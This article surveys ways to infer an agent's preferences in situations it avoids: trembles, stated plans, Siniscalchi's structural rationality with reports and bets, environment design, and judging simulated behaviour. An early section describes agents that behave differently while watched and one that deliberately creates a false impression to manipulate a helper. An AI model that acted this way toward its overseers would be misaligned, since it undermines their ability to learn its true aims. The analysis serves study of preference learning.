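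Deliberate visits to D happen when D is unusually attractive, so they are a biased sample of the agent's preferences there. An observer who recorded more about each run might notice that every move Left occurred in the same circumstances, but could not detect this pattern if those circumstances occurred only once. Errors from a random device avoid most of the bias, because the device is no more likely to send the agent to D when D is unusually attractive than at any other time.

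### Demonstrators who know they are watched

An agent may also act differently because someone is watching. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 2% chance that the agent Stays only while someone is recording it, and would otherwise Leave. Either way, every recording will show it Staying, apart from slips, so collecting more recordings won't change the observer's 2% estimate.

Trembles don't reveal what the agent would do at D if no one were watching, because an agent that slips and ends up there still knows it is being watched. It might prefer Right but go Left to make a good impression, in which case 99 moves Left out of 100 show only what it intends to do in front of an observer. The recordings never include a situation in which the agent is unwatched.

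An agent that knows how the observer reasons may also depart from its usual path on purpose. Suppose a helper will raise the payoff of Left from 1 to 3 as soon as it thinks the agent probably prefers to Leave. An agent that currently prefers to Stay can Leave in the first run, getting 1 instead of 2, to raise the helper's belief that it prefers to Leave from 2% to 67%. It can then Leave in every later run and get 3 instead of 2, which makes up for the loss in a single run. The agent's first departure was deliberate, but it didn't show that the agent preferred D as it was.

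Economists study this kind of behaviour in models of reputation, where a small chance that a player has unusual preferences gives ordinary players a reason to act as if they had them too. Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine point out that these models lengthen the game while holding that chance fixed, whereas their own model shrinks the chance in a given game. When the chance is fixed and the game is long enough, outcomes that were not Nash equilibria of the original game can become equilibria. A long series of recordings is closer to the reputation models. If the demonstrator benefits from what the observer believes, each additional run gives it more reason to create a false impression early.

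## Can off-path preferences be elicited without waiting for a mistake?

An observer who relies on mistakes may wait a long time for one, and then has to decide whether it was a mistake. The observer can instead learn what an agent wants in a situation it avoids by asking the agent what it would do there, changing the environment so that the agent no longer avoids the situation, or showing someone an imagined course of behaviour and asking them to judge it.

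### Selten's strategy method

In 1967, eight years before his paper on trembles, Selten proposed a way to collect decisions for every point in a game. Brandts and Charness (2011) explain in *The strategy versus the direct-response method* that subjects first played the game in the ordinary way until they understood it. Each then wrote down a complete strategy, which they could discuss with the experimenters and revise as the experiment went on. Most researchers now use a simpler version, in which subjects only state what they would do at each point where they might have to move.

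An experiment by Charness and Rabin shows how much data asking in advance can add. The first player could take an outside option worth 550 to each player, or pass the decision to the second player, who chose either 400 for each of them or 750 for the first player and 375 for the second. Only 5 of 66 first players passed, but the researchers got 66 decisions from second players by asking them in advance. At that rate, waiting for 66 second players to get a turn would have taken about 870 pairs.

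The stated plan normally binds the subject, which changes the game. *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method* argues that, if the payoffs differ only in scale and starting point, the new game is essentially the strategic form of the old one, in which everyone picks a complete strategy at the start. Empty threats are harder to rule out in that form. Rasmusen's monopolist could commit to a price war at no cost, as long as it expected the other firm to stay out. Brandts and Charness cite a 1994 experiment in which people were much more likely to use or fear empty threats when they saw a simple game as a table instead of a tree. The effect shrank or disappeared in more complex games.

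### Do stated plans match behaviour?

Brandts and Charness found 29 comparisons between plans people stated in advance and decisions they made on the spot. Sixteen showed no difference, four showed a difference and nine gave mixed results. The clearest pattern was that people punished more when they decided on the spot, which was the result in all five studies that measured punishment. The table gives figures from three of them.

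| Situation | Would punish or reject, stated in advance | Did so on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| Partner chose the unfavourable action, as announced | 12% | 27% |
| Partner chose the unfavourable action after promising otherwise | 28% | 56% |
| Partner was selfish, and punishment was cheap | 0% | 42% |
| Partner offered 2 units out of 10 | 61% | 100% |

Differences like these can mislead an observer who infers preferences from frequencies. In the second row, the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 gives a gap of 0.94 in favour of not punishing when applied to the stated plans, but a gap of 0.24 in favour of punishing when applied to the actual decisions.

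People sometimes plan to be harsher than they turn out to be. In one of the mixed studies, the researchers recommended a harsh strategy that answered any defection with permanent defection. Of 30 choices, 8 were inconsistent with the strategy the subject had submitted, typically because the subject had adopted the harsh strategy and then relented. In another study, 80 people stated how much they would return to a partner and could pay a small fee to revise the amount after learning what the partner had done. Twelve did, six raising the amount and six lowering it.

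Comparisons between situations seem more reliable than absolute levels. In the first two rows of the table, deception roughly doubled the rate of punishment under both methods. Brandts and Charness knew of no such effect that appeared under the strategy method but not in direct play.

These comparisons all need some people to reach the decision, since otherwise there is no behaviour to compare with the plans. The evidence is therefore weakest for situations that nobody enters, where the strategy method would be most useful.

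### Why bets on unreached decisions fail

Someone who is certain a decision will never arise loses nothing by answering questions about it carelessly. Economists often encourage careful answers about beliefs by offering side bets, so that someone who says an event is likely can win money by betting on it. Siniscalchi shows why side bets don't work for decisions off the path, using the game in which Ann can go Out, which gives each player 2, or go In, after which she and Bob choose concerts simultaneously.

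Suppose Ann stays Out because she expects Bob to pick Stravinsky, and Bob expects her to pick Stravinsky too if she ever went In. An experimenter who wants to check these beliefs could try four kinds of bet or question:

- Offer Bob a bet on Ann's concert once she has gone In. She never goes In, so the experimenter never gets to offer it.
- Ask Bob at the start how likely each of Ann's complete plans is, then work out how likely Stravinsky is after In. Bob gives In a probability of zero, so this means dividing by zero.
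- Offer Bob a bet at the start that counts only if Ann goes In. He expects it to lapse, so he doesn't care which side he takes.
- Offer Ann a bet at the start on Bob's concert. By going Out she prevents Bob from choosing one, so nobody can settle the bet.

In the third of these, the bet pays 1 if Ann goes In and picks Stravinsky, and the alternative pays 0.5 if she goes In at all. Once Ann had gone In, Bob would think the bet worth twice as much as the alternative. Before the game, he is sure she won't go In, so he thinks both are worth nothing. Siniscalchi gives a sequential equilibrium in which Bob takes the alternative, so the experimenter would wrongly conclude that Bob gives Stravinsky a probability of at most 0.5.

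### Structural rationality

Siniscalchi's solution is to assume that people take surprises into account when they plan. The definition of structural rationality starts from a player's beliefs at every point where that player might have to move, including points the player doesn't expect to reach. A perturbation of these beliefs is a sequence of probability distributions over the other players' strategies. Each distribution must give some chance to strategies that make each of those points reachable, and the sequence must approach the player's actual beliefs at every point. A strategy is structurally rational if, for some perturbation, it maximises the payoff the player expects before the game under every distribution in the sequence.

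One step of a perturbation for Bob might assign probability 0.999 to Ann going Out, 0.00099 to In followed by Stravinsky, and 0.00001 to In followed by Bach. Planning Stravinsky is then worth 0.999 × 2 + 0.00099 × 3 = 2.00097 to Bob, while planning Bach is worth 1.99801. The difference shrinks as In becomes less likely but never disappears, so Stravinsky is Bob's only structurally rational plan.

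These trembles exist only in Bob's beliefs, so even if Ann goes Out every time, he still plans as if she might not go Out. The definition also doesn't specify how surprises come about. When a player's beliefs don't settle which of two surprises is more likely, different perturbations can make either one more likely and so justify different strategies. In Selten's perfect equilibrium, by contrast, all of a player's strategies must be best replies to the same sequence of trembles.

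### Eliciting beliefs with reports and bets

Siniscalchi uses this assumption to design an experiment with two phases.

1. Each player privately reports a complete strategy and chooses a side of any bet on offer. The experimenter selects one player at random.
2. The selected player plays the original game against the experimenter, who carries out the strategies that the others reported. The selected player doesn't have to follow their own report.

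Players who were not selected get a fixed payment. The selected player gets one of three prizes, each with probability 1/3: the payoff from the game, the payoff from the bet, or a small bonus. The player receives the bonus only if they acted consistently with their own report. Bets depend on what the other players reported, not on what happens in the second phase.

Bob can't gain by reporting a false strategy. His report affects a game only when someone else plays, and then he gets a fixed payment whatever happens. When he plays, he can choose freely but loses the bonus if he contradicts his report. Because he takes seriously the possibility that Ann reported In, he reports what he would actually do after In.

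The same reasoning gives Bob a reason to bet honestly. With the probabilities above, the bet on Stravinsky is worth 0.00099 and the alternative 0.0005, so he takes the bet. The experimenter can narrow down the probability Bob gives to Stravinsky by varying the 0.5. Ann's bet works too, because the experimenter can settle it using the concert Bob has reported, even if she goes Out.

Siniscalchi proves that structurally rational players will play as they would have in the original game, report strategies consistent with that play, and reveal their beliefs through their bets. The proof assumes that each player's beliefs about the others' reports match their beliefs about how the others would have played.

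The experimenter could instead force Ann to go In occasionally, but this might change the beliefs the experiment is meant to measure. Bob can use forward induction only if Ann chose In herself rather than being sent there by a device. Siniscalchi rejects mechanical trembles in 2018 slides on the theory, both for this reason and because their details matter.

### Decisions that an agent rules out itself

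The trembles in this theory affect a player's beliefs about other people, not about the player's own choices. In the game with Ann and Bob, if Ann plans to go Out, she can report either concert as the one she would pick after In. Both plans give her the same payoff against every strategy of Bob's, so they remain equally good however the experimenter perturbs her beliefs about him. Her report therefore shows that she would go Out, but not what she would do if she went In.

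The agent in the Stay or Leave example is in Ann's position, because only its own choice keeps it away from D. Whether it reports Left or Right would not affect its payoff. Selten's players would have a reason to choose between the two, because they allow for the chance that they will reach D by mistake.

The theory does apply if something outside the agent can send it to D. Suppose the agent is certain that Staying will work, but a fault in the environment, which has probability q, would send it to D. Planning Left is then worth 2(1 − q) + q, and planning Right is worth 2(1 − q). Left is better for every q above zero, so a structurally rational agent reports Left, although it expects never to need the plan. This fits a helper who wants to know what to do after a fault or a shove.

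### From beliefs to utilities

Siniscalchi's experiment measures what players believe about one another, on the assumption that the experimenter already knows how they value the payoffs. A companion paper also covers what an agent's choices would reveal about its values. Its main idea is the implausible event, which the agent is virtually certain won't happen. An agent treats an event as implausible if it would never accept even a tiny loss for a prize that it would get only if the event happened. The agent still prefers a better outcome to a worse one in that event, as long as the choice leaves it no worse off if the event doesn't happen.

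The paper's example is a carmaker deciding whether to research batteries or fuel cells, neither of which it expects to work. If the research costs the carmaker anything, it does none, no matter how large the possible profit. If a subsidy covers the whole cost, it prefers research to doing nothing.

*Foundations for Structural Preferences* (Siniscalchi, 2026) proves that if an agent's choices satisfy eight axioms, they determine its beliefs after every event it might observe, and its utility up to a change of units and starting point. One axiom requires every such event to matter for some choice. Another requires that mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change which is better. Structural rationality is the smallest departure from ordinary expected utility that meets these conditions. An agent that maximised expected utility would be indifferent beforehand to anything that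 follows an event with zero probability, so its earlier choices would reveal nothing about its preferences after that event.

If a fault might send the agent to D, an observer could use this result to measure the gap there. The observer asks the agent to choose in advance between getting Left at D and getting a gamble there that gives either 2, the payoff of Staying, or 0, the payoff of Right. The agent prefers Left if the chance of 2 is below one half and the gamble if it is above. So the payoff of Left is halfway between those of Right and Staying, and an observer who knows those two can calculate it.

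This works only if an outcome has the same value to the agent wherever the agent receives it. If reaching D would change what the agent wants, as anger seems to change people's willingness to punish, its earlier choices won't show that change.

The agent may also be unable to rank some options. If the carmaker has no idea which of these unlikely technologies is more likely to work, it may have no preference between a bet on batteries and a bet on fuel cells, and doubling the prize for batteries wouldn't give it one. If an experimenter forced it to choose, its choice wouldn't reveal a preference. Siniscalchi suggests adapting recent methods that let people decline to choose.

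### Do people plan for events they think impossible?

The evidence is indirect. Siniscalchi described the theory in 2018 as "loosely inspired" by research on the strategy method, in which many people give sensible answers about decisions they may never face. But most of those decisions had a real chance of arising. Second players in Charness and Rabin's experiment would have had a turn in about 8% of pairs, so anyone who expected this had an ordinary reason to answer carefully. A better test would ask people about a decision they were sure they would never face, and check whether their answers still changed with the stakes.

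The incentives in Siniscalchi's experiment would also be very weak in that case. If Ann has reported Out, Bob gets his bonus whatever he said he would do after In, because nothing he does can contradict that answer. By definition, he wouldn't give up even a cent to be right about what follows an implausible event. The effort of thinking about the question, or the embarrassment of admitting to an unkind plan, could therefore outweigh the reward for a careful answer.

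### Choosing the environment

Instead of asking about D, an observer can change the environment so that the agent has to act there. If the agent in the Stay or Leave example follows Boltzmann choice with β = 5, estimating the gap at D with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 89,000 ordinary runs. Starting every run at D would reduce that to about 600.

Amin and Singh ask how quickly an observer could learn the rewards of a faultless agent by choosing where each action leads. They first allow the experimenter to create any environment with the same states, and to see what the agent would do in every state. The experimenter then needs two kinds of test:

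1. To find the most rewarding state, pair up the states. In each one, the agent can stay put or move to the partner state, and its choice shows which of the two it prefers. Repeat this with the preferred states until only one is left. A similar contest finds the least rewarding state.
2. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble that leads permanently to the best or the worst state. If it stays, the next gamble has a better chance of the best state. If it gambles, the next one has a worse chance.

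With 100 states, each contest takes seven rounds. Seven rounds of gambles then measure every reward to within 1% of the difference between the highest and lowest rewards, so about 21 environments are enough. The number of environments needed grows logarithmically with d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error.

An observer can use the gambles to learn more than a ranking, even from an agent that makes no mistakes. At D, an agent with the original payoffs would give up Left for a 60% chance of 2, which is worth 1.2, but not for a 40% chance, which is worth 0.8. The observer learns that Left is worth between 0.8 and 1.2.

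Amin and Singh consider this degree of control unrealistic, so they also study an experimenter who must choose from a fixed list of environments. For each environment, their greedy procedure calculates the minimum amount of the feasible reward set that the agent's behaviour there could rule out. The experimenter observes the agent in the environment where this minimum is largest, then repeats the calculation with the remaining rewards.

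The best possible procedure might plan many steps ahead. If it could guarantee to rule out a certain volume of rewards with n environments, the greedy procedure comes within ε of that volume after n × ln(volume/ε) environments. To get within 1% of what the best procedure guarantees with 10 environments, the greedy one needs about 46. The proof relies on the fact that trying an environment later never rules out more rewards than trying it earlier. In this example, each greedy step therefore closes at least a tenth of the remaining gap, and after 46 steps less than 1% is left.

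In one test, the agent moved around a 10-by-10 grid where one state had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The experimenter could add walls. In one illustration, an agent always walks to its favourite square, so its behaviour doesn't show whether it also values a second square. When walls put the favourite at least 11 steps away and leave the second within 4 steps, the agent goes to the second.

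The best method that used a single maze had an error above 5 in the state it estimated worst. After 25 mazes, the greedy procedure reduced this error to 0.27 on average, while the better of two methods that chose mazes at random reduced it to 0.97. An error close to 1 is large enough that it can hide one of the smaller rewards completely.

The greedy procedure treats all reductions in the feasible set as equally valuable. An observer who cares mainly about D should give more weight to rewards that differ on D, or the procedure may run its experiments on states the agent visits anyway.

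### Combining several experts

Rolland and colleagues assume Boltzmann agents, which sometimes make mistakes, instead of faultless ones. Before observing any agents, a researcher can use their test to look for environments in which behavior would identify the reward. A single agent can also be enough if its environment changes over time, its reward stays the same, and it adapts to each change.

The test can be misleading if the researcher has only estimates of where actions lead, because small errors can make two environments look more different than they are. Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin that allows for these errors. Halving the error in the estimates takes about four times as many samples.

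Their experiments also show that full identification may be unnecessary. In a grid where wind pushed the agent around, the full reward could not be identified. But after observing agents in four environments with different wind patterns, the researchers could plan optimally for new patterns, and observing more agents brought no further improvement. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, two environments were not enough to identify an unrestricted reward, but they were once the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, existing capital and new investment.

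An observer who changes the environment must assume that the agent's reward stays the same and that the agent knows how the new environment works. An agent that has just lost the option to Stay may be exploring when it makes its first moves at D. It may also realise that someone is testing it.

### Judging hypothetical behaviour

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2020) describes ReQueST, a method that elicits preferences without putting the agent into the situation. ReQueST first learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, then uses it to generate imaginary behaviour. A person labels this behaviour with rewards, and ReQueST trains a reward model on the labels. A machine plans with the reward model only after this training is complete.

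The method selects behaviour for the person to judge that the current reward model rates very highly or very poorly, that several versions of the model rate differently, or that is unlike anything the person has already judged. The highly rated examples can expose mistakes in the reward model before a machine acts on them. In tests with simulated users on a navigation task and a car-racing game, the learned rewards transferred better to new starting conditions than those from earlier methods.

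Rahtz and colleagues tested the method with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022). Contractors supplied safe demonstrations, which the researchers used to build the simulator. The contractors then judged the simulated behaviour. The resulting agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by ordinary trial and error.

In the Stay or Leave example, the observer could show a judge two simulated runs, one of Leaving and going Left and one of Leaving and going Right. The judge's choice between them gives the ranking, and numerical ratings could give the size of the difference. But if every recording shows Staying, the simulator has no data about D, so the judge may be rating events that would never happen there. Even with an accurate simulator, these judgements reveal the judge's preferences, which may differ from the demonstrator's.

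### Cost, safety and assumptions

| Method | Does the agent enter D? | What the observer has to assume | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for slips | Occasionally | A slip doesn't affect the next move | It can take a very large number of runs |
| Asking for plans | No | People know what they would do and say so honestly | Plans can differ from behaviour, especially under provocation |
| Reports with bets | No | People plan for events they think virtually impossible | The incentives are tiny, and choices the agent rules out itself stay hidden |
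| Changing the environment | Yes, by design | The agent wants the same things in the new environment and understands it | Someone has to build the environment, and D may be dangerous |
| Judging imagined behaviour | No | The simulator is right about D, and the judge wants what the agent wants | It needs many judgements and data about D |

The safest methods give the least direct evidence. An instructor can safely ask a driver what they would protect in a skid, or show them a film of one. Making the car skid on a public road would be much more informative, but too dangerous to do. A skid pan is a compromise, although a driver who knows there is nothing to hit may act differently from one who sees a pedestrian.

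An observer can partly check the safe methods by using them on several situations, then creating the harmless ones to see what people do. If 12 of 80 people choose differently from how they said they would, the observer has some idea of how far to trust the other answers. This only helps with D if people predict their behaviour there about as well as they do elsewhere, and the results on punishment suggest that their accuracy depends on the situation.
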